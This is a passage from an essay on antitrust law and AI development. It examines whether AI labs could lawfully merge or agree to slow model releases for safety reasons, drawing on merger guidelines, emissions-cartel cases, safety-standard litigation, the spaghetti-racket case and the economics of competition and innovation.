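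Their biggest difficulty is the other labs. In the earlier example the merged company has 35 percent of the market, and its two remaining rivals have 35 and 30. If one of them releases a model that can find the same flaws in hospital software, criminals will use that model, the hospitals will lose their $2bn anyway, and A's customers will have waited for nothing. A and B could be certain of ending the race only by buying the other labs too. But the agencies wrote in section 3.3 that efficiencies that would not prevent a monopoly cannot justify a merger that may tend to create one, so a merger that is more likely to end the race is also harder to defend.

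Because of the condition about preventing a loss of competition, the safety benefit has to be considered in two parts. Some of it goes to the labs' own customers. A business may well prefer a model that has had six more months of testing, because it is less likely to leak data or delete files. That is an improvement in quality, and the labs could try to prove that customers value it more than they mind the wait. The rest of the benefit goes to people outside the market, such as a hospital that has never bought an AI model. Protecting that hospital does not make A and B compete harder for customers, so this part of the claim fails by definition, however large the benefit and however good the evidence. In 2010 the agencies had left themselves some discretion to consider benefits in another market if these were "inextricably linked" with benefits in the market under review. That might help a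 lab whose safety work benefits both customers and outsiders, but the lab would still have to show the benefit to customers first.

The whole claim fails the fourth condition by definition. The labs have more time only because they have stopped competing to release first. An agency would call that an anticompetitive reduction in innovation, and the condition bars the labs from counting anything that results from one. The labs might argue from the 2023 wording that a later release does not worsen anyone's "terms". I think this argument is weak, since the agencies treat slower innovation as a harm to customers throughout the same document.

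Meeting the first condition also makes the fourth harder to meet. To show that only a merger can give them time, the labs have to prove that rivalry was taking it away. The stronger their proof, the clearer it is that the extra time comes from eliminating rivalry.

A good lawyer would anticipate this and describe the merger differently. Perhaps A has the best tools for finding dangerous behaviour in a model, and B has the computing power to run them at full scale. Together they could finish safety testing in three months that would take either lab nine alone. This benefit comes from combining complementary assets, just as T-Mobile's came from combining spectrum, and it could meet all four conditions if the labs proved it. The merged company would then get credit for doing safety work faster, but still none for slowing a release.

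The fourth condition matters because almost any pair of rivals could say that competition makes them hasty. Two airlines could claim that a merger would leave them more time for maintenance, and two drug companies could claim the same for clinical trials. Some of these claims might be sincere. But if enforcers accepted relief from competition as a benefit, they would have to weigh it in every case, and the merging firms would hold most of the evidence. The drawback of refusing is that enforcers never consider whether a particular delay would have protected anyone.

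### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI has published something close to the labs' argument. In its 2018 Charter, it said it was worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To avoid such a race, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

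The Charter does not mention a merger, and OpenAI could keep much of the promise without one. If it chose to assist the leading project by merging with it, the promise to "start assisting" could describe a real efficiency, provided OpenAI brought researchers, computing power or safety methods that the other project lacked. But antitrust lawyers would see the promise to "stop competing" as a description of the harm, and an enforcer would surely quote it in the first few pages of a complaint, much as the Department of Justice quoted Visa's remark about an insurance policy.

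OpenAI could point out that it made the promise in public, before it had a commercial product to protect, and that the promise would benefit a rival. These facts are good evidence of its motives, but they would not help much under the four conditions, which concern a merger's effects.

The promise might not produce a delay. OpenAI's help could let the leading project finish sooner, and nothing in the clause obliges that project to use its lead for safety work. If the help did speed up development, that would be easier to credit under merger law than a delay. The clause also depends on judgments that would be difficult to verify. Lawyers would have to show that the other project was safety-conscious and within about two years of building something nobody had built before.

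### Europe's longer list of benefits

The European Commission published its draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) on 30 April and planned to finish the work in the last quarter of the year. The new guidelines would replace separate ones from 2004 and 2008. The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* later reported that the Commission was to adopt them "early next week". The final wording may differ from the draft, since Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported that officials meant to clarify parts of it.

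In the draft, the Commission invites merging firms to present a "theory of benefit" alongside its own theory of harm. Its conditions are still much like the American ones, since a benefit must be verifiable, specific to the merger and good for consumers, as Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* explains. But the Commission now lists more benefits that might qualify, including resilience, sustainability, and what it calls dynamic efficiencies, which make a firm more able or more willing to invest and innovate. It accepts that these may take time to reach consumers.

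As an example of how a merger can benefit innovation, the European Commission describes a merged firm that moves scarce resources between research projects, making success much more likely or development much faster. The Commission considers this more plausible if the firm keeps parallel lines of research going. It does not list longer development as a benefit.

The Commission is also quicker to find harm in lost innovation than benefit in promised innovation. It can find harm without identifying a product that will fail to appear, because it regards rivalry in innovation as having "competitive value in the present". To claim a benefit, merging firms have to explain with concrete evidence what they will develop and why consumers will gain. The lawyers writing for Wolters Kluwer reasonably object to this mismatch, because they want firms to get credit for uncertain innovation. Fixing the mismatch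 would not solve the problem for A and B, because the Commission values the race they want to end.

The draft leaves more room for benefits to people other than the buyer. The European Commission recognises that customers may care how a product affects others. Some people, for example, pay more for food grown with less damage to the environment. The Commission suggests measuring this by what customers are willing to pay, using surveys if necessary. It also recognises collective benefits, which reach a wider part of society, and its account of resilience includes the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A lab could therefore survey its customers on how much they would give up to protect hospitals from attack, though the results would be of little use to an American enforcer applying section 3.3.

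But the Commission requires a collective benefit to fully compensate substantially all the customers whom the merger harms. Suppose a six-month delay to a new model costs the labs' European customers $0.5bn and saves hospitals $2bn. If the hospitals that buy the labs' models account for $0.3bn of that saving, only that $0.3bn clearly counts, and it is less than the $0.5bn loss. Even if their share were $0.6bn, an architecture firm that wanted the model for its drawings would have waited six months for no benefit of its own. The labs would have to show that such firms care enough about hospitals to consider the wait worthwhile.

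Timing would make their task harder. The Commission may give less weight to an effect the later it is likely to arrive, and it wants future benefits to be larger and more certain when the harm is immediate. Customers would notice a delayed model at once, but a disaster that the delay might prevent could be years away, and might not have happened even without the delay.

The labs probably could not get around the American fourth condition under the draft either. The European Commission refuses to count savings on a firm's inputs when they result directly from a merger's anticompetitive effects, such as when higher prices reduce demand and the firm buys less. It does not say whether the same reasoning covers time for safety work. But the labs would gain that time by ending a rivalry that the Commission wants to protect, so it would be surprising if officials counted the extra time as a benefit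 while refusing to count the input savings.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness*, the European Commission has never cleared a merger because of efficiencies alone. That may change. One lawyer told The Business Times that judges have very limited control over how officials weigh efficiencies against harm, while another thought that any approval based on the new approach would face a substantial risk in court. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, predicted "carnage" because he expected consultants to overwhelm regulators with claims about benefits.

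Britain may be slightly more favorable to the labs. Under proposed guidance described by Wolters Kluwer, the Competition and Markets Authority would consider benefits in any UK market, so benefits to hospitals could count even if hospitals were not the labs' customers. The labs would still have to prove the benefit and persuade the authority that reducing competition is an acceptable way to produce it.

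National governments in the European Union have a separate power to protect public security and certain other interests when companies merge. They can use it to block a merger or attach conditions to one, but not to save a merger that the Commission has prohibited. So if the Commission prohibited a merger between two AI labs, a government could not use this power to allow it, even if it feared that a race between the labs would threaten public security.

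## How courts have judged agreements to slow or block new technology

Labs A and B could also stay separate and agree not to release new models for six months. Section 1 of the Sherman Act would then apply in the United States, as the subscribers suing the AI developers say it already does. A judge would find few precedents. According to Gilbert and Melamed, antitrust enforcement took little account of any link between market structure and innovation for most of the twentieth century. The Supreme Court's 1911 opinion upholding the break-up of Standard Oil did not mention any harm to innovation in refining.

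The existing cases mostly went badly for defendants. Carmakers accused of holding back cleaner engines settled. Manufacturers who used safety codes to shut out a competitor's product lost, as did a professional society that argued to the Supreme Court that competition was dangerous. The defendant fared better in the main exception, a case about a tennis racket.

### The carmakers and the smog

In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution-control devices for cars. Exhaust fumes then caused about 60 percent of the country's air pollution, according to TIME's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, and the federal government had encouraged the companies to work on the problem together. The Department alleged that since 1953 they had used this cooperation to slow the work.

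Part of the case concerned a simple device that feeds unburned petrol from the crankcase, the housing below the cylinders, back into the engine. General Motors had developed it, and it added only $5 to $10 to the price of a car. The companies fitted it to all their cars starting with the 1963 models. The Department claimed that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed among themselves to wait.

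The Department also accused executives of lying when they said it would be "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. It alleged that the companies managed to do so only because firms outside the industry had developed similar devices. California had decided to require exhaust controls once its officials had approved at least two workable ones, so outside firms could trigger the requirement by developing them. The Department also alleged that the companies had used a patent-sharing agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for pollution-control patents. Under such an agreement, an inventor with a good device would in effect have had only one buyer.

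An agreement like this can do a lot of damage because drivers gain little from buying a cleaner car when the air they breathe depends on everyone else's exhaust. Carmakers therefore had only a weak commercial reason to install the devices early, but any company that did would have shown regulators that the others could too. As long as no company moved first, they could all keep saying it was impossible.

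The companies denied the charges, which Chrysler said would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work the government wanted. A grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, and the two sides settled before trial after eight months of negotiation. As the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recounted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), states, counties and cities objected to the settlement because they wanted an admission of liability to support their own claims for triple damages. The companies refused, and the judge approved the settlement without an admission in October 1969. The Supreme Court affirmed the following March.

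The settlement was a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. It barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). Under the court's later *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), the companies could not agree to limit the development of pollution controls or delay their installation, but they could still do lawful research together. Two carmakers could share a laboratory to finish a device sooner, so long as each decided for itself when to install it.

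Plaintiffs who sued for damages had little success. In 1973, the judge in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* noted that the plaintiffs had conceded they were not trying to prove any specific delay. Three years later, a federal appeals court dismissed suits by 22 states and other plaintiffs alleging a sixteen-year conspiracy (Environmental Law Reporter, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1976).

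The case is a weak precedent because no court found that the carmakers had delayed anything. But if the allegations were true, the companies were slowing a protective technology, one that lowers the risk posed by another technology. Millions of people would have breathed dirtier air for at least a year so that the companies could save a few dollars a car. Assuming that faster innovation is better would have led to the right answer, even though most of the people who stood to gain were not the carmakers' customers.

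### Cleaner than the law required

The European Commission later brought a similar case, and this time the companies admitted taking part. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases with selective catalytic reduction, a system that injects a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

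JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen for emissions technology* (2021) reports that the German carmakers Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche held frequent technical meetings about emissions technology between 25 June 2009 and 1 October 2014. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) describes how they colluded to set common AdBlue tank sizes and refill distances. Each company then knew that its competitors would not surprise it with a much cleaner car.

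Commissioner Vestager said that the five carmakers had the technology but had avoided competing to "clean better than what is required by law", according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. The case matters to the argument that competition authorities can leave safety entirely to regulators, because the Commission punished the companies for agreeing not to try to do better than the legal minimum.

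The European Commission fined the carmakers €875,189,000, according to the press release reprinted in EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. The Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had to pay about €502m and BMW about €373m. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished companies solely for restricting technical development, with no price-fixing or division of customers. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case first sanction of an anti competitive agreement* notes that it reduced every company's fine by 20 percent, largely because the legal theory was new. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank.

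The Commission presented the case as a contribution to its environmental programme, the Green Deal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. That was reasonable, since the companies had again held back a protective technology. But the legal theory would have been much the same if they had agreed to limit something dangerous. For example, several German carmakers are widely reported to have had an informal understanding since the 1980s to limit the top speed of most of their cars to 250 kilometres an hour. That would also restrict what engineers could offer drivers, though most people would object to it less.

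### The European text

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU's counterpart to Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It explicitly mentions limits on technical development, whereas American judges must infer from the Sherman Act's general wording that a limit on innovation can restrain trade. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. Its list of examples includes, just after price-fixing, agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" (Article 101(1)(b)).

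Article 101(3) then allows an exemption. The companies must show that their agreement improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes "technical or economic progress", and that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable to that benefit, and the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

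Both halves of the article therefore contain the presumption that faster innovation benefits consumers. The first lists limits on technical development as an example of harm, and the second lists technical progress as a reason to exempt an agreement. Two AI labs that wanted an exemption for a slowdown would have to describe it as progress. They could argue that a model released six months later with far fewer dangerous faults is better technology, and they might persuade the Commission if their customers agreed. If all the leading labs joined, they would also have to explain what competition remained.

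The Commission has exempted an agreement that took products off the market. In a decision published in 2000, it considered a plan by the companies that made nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient ones. It found that the plan restricted competition, because some customers would lose the cheap machines they might have bought, but exempted it anyway. Buyers would recover the extra cost of the remaining machines through lower electricity bills, and the Commission estimated that the benefits to society from reduced pollution were more than seven times that cost.

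This is probably the most encouraging European precedent for companies that want to limit a harmful product together. But the manufacturers were replacing old technology with newer machines that already existed, and the customers who paid more for those machines saved money on electricity. Labs that delayed a new model would keep the older technology in use. They would also find it much harder to estimate the damage they had prevented, because it can't be measured directly, as electricity use can.

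### Safety codes as a way to exclude competitors

American courts have been suspicious of safety arguments partly because companies have misused them. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a competitor of Hydrolevel helped arrange a letter from the engineering society suggesting that Hydrolevel's boiler safety device was unsafe, then used the letter to discourage customers from buying it.

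A boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode, so manufacturers fit a device that cuts off the fuel when the water drops too far. McDonnell & Miller had dominated sales of these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a smaller company, introduced one that used an electronic probe. Some versions waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, because water surges in a working boiler and a momentary dip can cause a false reading. In 1971 Hydrolevel won over a Brooklyn gas company that had been an important customer of McDonnell & Miller.

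The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes safety codes for boilers, which most states had written into law. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the relevant part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and drafted a question to ASME about devices with a time delay. ASME's staff passed the question to the chairman, who drafted a reply saying that a delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. ASME sent the reply on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

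When Hydrolevel found out and complained, ASME told it that the code was not intended to prohibit time delays, but by then Hydrolevel's business had already suffered. Hydrolevel sued, and the Supreme Court held ASME liable even though the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The volunteers had acted with ASME's apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably took them to be speaking for the society. The justices thought that an organisation with so much influence over which products people could sell should have a strong reason to watch its volunteers.

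*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) raised a more serious safety question. Electricians run wires through pipes called conduit, which at the time were mostly steel. Indian Head made plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install and easier to bend. In 1980 it asked the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopt, to approve plastic conduit for more kinds of building. One of the association's expert panels agreed. The steel companies argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, which is a real concern.

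The proposal still needed a majority at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, instead of leaving the decision to people who could judge it. They spent more than $100,000 on this. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their objections. The association rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390.

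A jury found against Allied Tube and awarded Indian Head $3.8m in lost profits, an amount that antitrust law triples. Allied Tube told the Supreme Court that it had only been trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code, which is lawful even when the motive is selfish. The Court rejected this defense because the association was a private body and some of its voters had a financial interest in the result. It also observed that any agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products.

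However, the Court said that private standards can help competition if they are based on the objective judgment of experts and set under procedures that prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the result. Companies may therefore help write a standard that keeps a dangerous product off the market, but they risk antitrust liability if they capture the process and use it against a competitor.

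In both cases the incumbents were slowing a product that might well have been an improvement, and Hydrolevel's was a safety device. The cases show why a judge would be wary of companies that say a rival's product needs more time. They are less relevant if every developer agrees to delay its own best product. The developers may still have selfish reasons, because a shared delay saves them all money, but they are not singling out a newcomer.

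### The engineers' argument

The National Society of Professional Engineers used its code of ethics to bar members from competing on price for a job, not to exclude a product. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation and ability before discussing the fee. The Department of Justice sued in 1972, and the society defended the ban on grounds of safety.

The society argued that engineers who had to bid against one another would offer unrealistically low prices and then skimp on the design, and that a client might not notice until the building collapsed. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the society's claim that price competition would be "dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare". The trial judge rejected the defence without deciding whether bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

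In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge did not need to decide whether this was true. Justice John Paul Stevens called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had judged that competition would produce better goods and services as well as lower prices. Stevens allowed that there might be occasional exceptions, but said that the Act's policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Under the rule of reason, a court should decide how a restraint affects competition. If the engineers thought competition was wrong for their profession, they could ask Congress for an exemption.

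He also rejected an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services, which he wrote would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people, but judges cannot protect the public by giving manufacturers monopoly privileges.

In *Northern Pacific*, Justice Black described the benefits of competition as the premise of the Sherman Act. Twenty years later, in *Professional Engineers*, Justice Stevens wrote that defendants could not dispute that premise in court. The case concerned fees, not innovation, but his reasoning covers any defence that amounts to saying competition is too dangerous. This makes it the biggest legal obstacle to a pacing agreement, meaning an agreement between AI developers to slow, pause or set conditions on the development of more capable models.

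Stevens had good reasons to reject the engineers' safety argument. As with mergers, almost any group of rivals could claim that competition makes them careless. The engineers' argument was also not very convincing, since a client who worries about a low bid can refuse it, and states license engineers and can punish those who do dangerous work.

However, Stevens's examples were all products that harm people when they are badly made. Competition can help with that problem, because customers avoid a manufacturer whose brakes fail. It helps much less with a dangerous innovation, because buyers want the product anyway. A defendant could try to distinguish the case on the ground that Stevens did not discuss such products, but the opinion's broad language would make that difficult.

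### What the engineers could still do

Stevens said that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition, and a professional rule that does so can survive under the rule of reason. For example, if the society wanted a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, it could ask the trial court for permission. Such a rule might make competition work better, because clients can compare bids properly when they can trust them.

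He also discussed an English case from 1711 about a baker who transferred his bakery and promised not to open another one nearby. The promise restrained trade, but without it the bakery would have been harder to sell, because a buyer would have worried that the baker would take his customers back. Judges have long accepted limited restraints like this because they make worthwhile transactions possible.

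AI developers could probably use the same reasoning to justify agreeing on a common way to report safety test results. Customers could then compare models, and a developer with a safer model could show that more easily. An agreement to release nothing until a certain date would give customers less to compare.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed that the bidding ban was unlawful but thought Stevens had gone too far in suggesting that a professional rule must promote competition to be lawful. He wrote that some rules might restrain competition more than trivially and still be important to the proper running of a profession, and he did not want to condemn them all in advance. His position seems more sensible for rules the Court had not yet considered, but later majorities have followed Stevens.

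In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court considered an agreement among dentists not to send X-rays to their patients' insurers, who wanted them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said that an insurer who looked only at an X-ray might refuse to pay for treatment a patient needed. The Court declined to apply the per se rule but still held the agreement unlawful. It compared the dentists' argument to the engineers', since both rested on the assumption that customers would make dangerous choices if the market gave them what they asked for. It also found no evidence that sending X-rays had harmed anyone's care.

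In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged limits on the education-related benefits that universities could give them. The NCAA, which runs most college sport, wanted gentler treatment under antitrust law, partly because it had social and educational aims. The justices unanimously refused, and said that an organisation seeking such an exemption should ask Congress. They did consider the NCAA's claim that fans value amateur sport as distinct from professional sport, which was a procompetitive justification because it concerned what the market offered its customers. The NCAA lost on the benefits at issue because the trial judge had found that it could preserve that distinction with fewer restrictions.

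As in merger review, an AI developer would therefore do better arguing that a pause gives customers a better product than arguing that it protects people outside the market. Felstead points out that a court might not consider either argument for a pacing agreement, because it could treat an agreement between rivals not to develop or release products as a limit on output and condemn it under the per se rule.

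### The spaghetti racket

In the early 1970s Werner Fischer, a horticulturist in Bavaria, invented a new way to string a tennis racket. An ordinary racket has one layer of interwoven strings. Fischer's had two layers of main strings, one on each side of the cross strings, and they could slide sideways. The strings held the ball longer and gave it much more topspin, the forward rotation that makes a ball dip sharply and then bounce high.

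In September 1977, low-ranked players using the racket beat several top professionals. Other players went on strike or threatened to boycott the French Championships. The International Tennis Federation (ITF) banned the racket from official competitions from 3 October while it investigated. It said it did not want "to stand in the way of technological progress", but had to be sure that new developments would benefit the game. In July 1978, its member associations replaced the temporary ban with Rule 4, which required strings to be interlaced or bonded where they crossed.

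Gunter Harz, Fischer's business partner, had set up a company in Omaha to sell a modified version called Play Spaghetti. He sued the United States Tennis Association (USTA), which had followed the temporary ban and voted for the new rule. In *Gunter Harz Sports v. US Tennis Ass'n* (1981), Judge Albert Schatz of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska ruled against him. Schatz accepted that the national associations had made an agreement covered by the Sherman Act, but found it reasonable.

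Harz wanted Judge Schatz to apply the per se rule, as courts had done when groups of competitors boycotted another firm. Schatz refused because the USTA did not make or sell rackets, and he found no agreement between the tennis authorities and any company that did. He instead applied the rule of reason in a form that courts use for industries that need to regulate themselves. He considered whether the ban had a legitimate purpose, whether it was reasonably related to that purpose, whether it went further than necessary, and whether the procedure was fair.

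Schatz accepted that the ITF wanted to preserve the character of tennis and keep its tournaments orderly. Good evidence showed that the racket put more spin on the ball. An Italian laboratory measured 17 percent more spin on average, and a study the USTA commissioned for the trial found that Harz's version was between 20 and 60 percent better at keeping and adding spin. The former professional Cliff Drysdale testified that nearly everyone would end up playing topspin shots, which would make tennis duller to watch. The coach Vic Braden calculated that a well-hit lob could force an opponent to climb nine feet up the back fence to reach it.

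A German university had studied the racket and concluded that it would not revolutionise tennis and should not be banned, and Harz had witnesses who agreed. Schatz did not think it was his job to choose between the conflicting experts. He held that the authorities could reasonably have reached their conclusion, even if he might have reached a different one.

He gave them similar latitude in rejecting less restrictive options. Harz had asked for a two-year trial of the racket, but Schatz thought the authorities could reasonably refuse one when players were already walking out. The chairman of the USTA's own equipment committee had suggested separate tournaments for unconventional rackets, but Schatz accepted the USTA's view that these would disrupt its rankings.

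The ITF had asked manufacturers for comments and had changed a draft of the rule after some objected that it would ban many ordinary rackets. It had also created a way to approve a racket that did not fit the rule if the applicant could show that it added no significant spin and would not otherwise change the game. Harz had never submitted Play Spaghetti for approval. In *Gunter Harz Sports Inc v. United States Tennis Association Inc* (1981), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit affirmed the judgment and particularly emphasized this approval process. It also rejected the USTA's argument that antitrust law should not apply to it, citing the enormous economic power the USTA had through its control of the sport.

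The ITF's approach was almost the reverse of the presumption that faster innovation benefits consumers. After the ITF adopted its rule, the inventor of an unconventional racket had to prove that the racket would do no harm before anyone could use it in an official match. Two levels of federal courts allowed this. An AI developer might be tempted to cite the case to defend a rule requiring its competitors to prove a new model safe before releasing it.

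### How far the tennis case travels

Tennis differs from AI in ways that would matter to a judge. Players need shared rules to have a match, and somebody has to write them. A racket that wins more points can also make the match worse. The harm from the racket fell on the sport's own players and spectators, so preventing it was an ordinary procompetitive justification. AI companies don't need common limits on their models to have a product to sell, and many of the people they might harm are outside the market.

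The USTA was also a more credible judge than a group of AI developers would be, because it earned nothing from conventional rackets. Developers who agreed to slow down would be competitors deciding how hard to compete, so the court in Nebraska would probably have treated them quite differently. If they handed the decision to an independent body of experts, their position would be closer to the USTA's, as long as they did not pack the body's meetings as the steel companies did.

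The ban also applied only to official competition. Harz could still sell his rackets for use elsewhere, though few keen players would buy a racket they could not use in tournaments. A pause on releasing AI models, by contrast, would leave customers with no way to get them.

The reasoning should apply to other sports disputes. When golf's authorities proposed to stop players from anchoring a long putter against the body, Sports Litigation Alert's *The Spaghetti (String) Incident* identified Harz's case as a likely precedent. Outside sport, the case may be most useful as a model of good procedure. The ITF began with a temporary measure, stated its concerns, invited evidence from the people affected, and left a way for a new design to win approval. Judges would view a safety rule with those features more favorably, but AI developers would still need to explain why they should be the ones to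 make it.

### Does restricting a harmful product injure consumers?

Antitrust lawyers treat lower output as a sign that consumers are worse off. In a 2005 article on harmful output and the tobacco industry, law professor Daniel Crane asked whether that is true of a product that harms the people who use it. If cigarette companies conspire to raise prices and people smoke less as a result, it is not obvious that smokers as a group are worse off.

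The assumption he questioned is still common. In *The Output-Welfare Fallacy*, Newman (2022) argues that the scholars who made consumer welfare the goal of antitrust also persuaded judges and enforcers to measure it by output. He thinks this is a mistake because many kinds of conduct can raise output while making people worse off, or lower output while making them better off. Other critics argue in ProMarket that competition can help industries such as tobacco and ultra-processed food increase demand for products that damage health. They want competition law to consider those effects.

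A hypothetical example helps separate the possible gains from the losses. Suppose smokers buy 100 million packs a year at $8 each. The cigarette companies then form a cartel and raise the price to $10, and sales fall to 90 million packs.

People who go on smoking pay an extra $2 for each of 90 million packs, or $180m. Smokers also give up 10 million packs they would have bought at the old price. Based on what they were willing to pay, they lose an average of about $1 in value on each of those packs, or $10m. An antitrust economist would therefore put smokers' total loss at $190m.

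Now suppose that each pack does harm to the smoker's health that he did not take into account when he bought it, perhaps because he was addicted or started at fifteen. Giving up 10 million packs would make smokers better off overall only if that harm came to more than $19 a pack, which it might well. But the benefit goes to those who cut down or quit. Those who smoke as much as before just pay more, and they could justifiably complain that the cartel had injured them. Any benefit to people who breathe secondhand smoke would be additional, but it would not count as a gain to buyers.

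The $180m also goes to the cigarette companies. A tax of $2 a pack could reduce smoking by the same amount and give the money to the public, so even people who want less smoking have a good reason to dislike a cartel. Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power Political Power and the Market for Bads*, considers a policy he calls Pigouvian concentration, under which enforcers would let producers of harmful goods merge so that higher prices reduce the harm. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing products for the damage they do to others. Hemel asks whether the policy would encourage companies to create new or worse harms, and whether it would give them enough political power to block a proper tax.

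In 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating sick smokers, and immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. Cigarette wholesalers sued, claiming that the settlement worked as a cartel because it discouraged the companies from competing for market share. A federal appeals court held in 2001 that the wholesalers had described an antitrust violation, but that the companies were immune because they had made the deal with state governments. The court did not treat a fall in smoking as a reason to excuse the companies.

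Crane's question is harder to dismiss when companies delay a dangerous product than when they raise the price of one. Nobody can overpay for an AI model that is not on sale, so there is no direct equivalent of the $180m. Customers lose six months' use of the new model, and they and everyone else avoid whatever harm it would have done in that time. But the developers would still be selling their existing models, and they could charge more for them if the agreement removed the threat of a better one. Their customers would then be in much the same position as the people who kept smoking.

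## What economics says about whether faster innovation is better

Judges seldom examine the assumption that competition produces innovation and that innovation makes people better off. Economists have studied both parts of it, but they have spent far more effort on whether firms facing competition innovate more than on whether people gain when innovation comes sooner. Their evidence on competition is mixed. They have strong evidence that innovation benefits people on average, but that average is a poor guide to any single technology.

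### Why a monopolist might not bother

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist can have less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because the monopolist's new product takes sales from its old one. Suppose a company earns $10m a year from the only product of its kind, and a better version would earn $15m. The company would gain only $5m a year by developing it, while a newcomer that replaced the old product would gain $15m. If development costs the equivalent of $8m a year, only the newcomer will go ahead. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it is why lab A waited after it merged with lab B.

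Gilbert and Melamed add that the replacement effect slows a whole market mainly when the monopolist also controls the staff, equipment or patents that the research requires. If other firms can do the same research, a monopolist that holds back may lose its $10m anyway.

A threatened monopolist may even outspend the newcomer, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982. Suppose a newcomer's arrival would cut the monopolist's annual profit from $10m to $3m, and the newcomer would earn $4m a year. The monopolist would pay up to $7m a year to keep the newcomer out, but the newcomer would pay at most $4m a year to get in. The monopolist could spend that money on inventing the new product first, or on buying the newcomer.

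Joseph Schumpeter defended monopoly less than this debate usually suggests. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he called large companies "the most powerful engine" of progress, because they could raise more money, attract better people and plan further ahead. Gilbert and Melamed point out that he was mostly praising size, and that he expected monopolies to last only until new products displaced them. In 1912 he had written that innovations typically came from new, small firms. He opposed "indiscriminate trust busting" but supported enforcement that considered the circumstances of each case.

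Patents complicate the argument further because they promise a temporary monopoly to whoever succeeds, which gives many people a reason to try. Arrow was writing about a company that already has a monopoly. A firm that innovates in the hope of gaining a monopoly can become complacent once it has one.

### The inverted U

By the end of the century, the standard theories predicted that more competition would reduce innovation, while the recent data mostly showed the opposite. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, offered a way to reconcile them. (Two of the five, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their theory of growth.)

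They studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in seventeen industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition by profit margins. An industry scored 1 if its companies earned nothing beyond the cost of their capital, and its score fell as margins rose.

Innovation increased with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U. In the preferred estimate, the peak comes at a competition score of about 0.95, which corresponds to an average margin of about 5 percent of sales. That is close to the median in the data, so there were many observations on each side of the peak.

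An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose two companies have equally good technology. When competition is gentle, each earns $10m, and one that pulled ahead would earn $14m. When competition is fierce, each earns $2m, and one that pulled ahead would earn $12m. Fierce competition raises the reward for pulling ahead from $4m to $10m because it reduces the profits of level companies more than those of a leader. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect.

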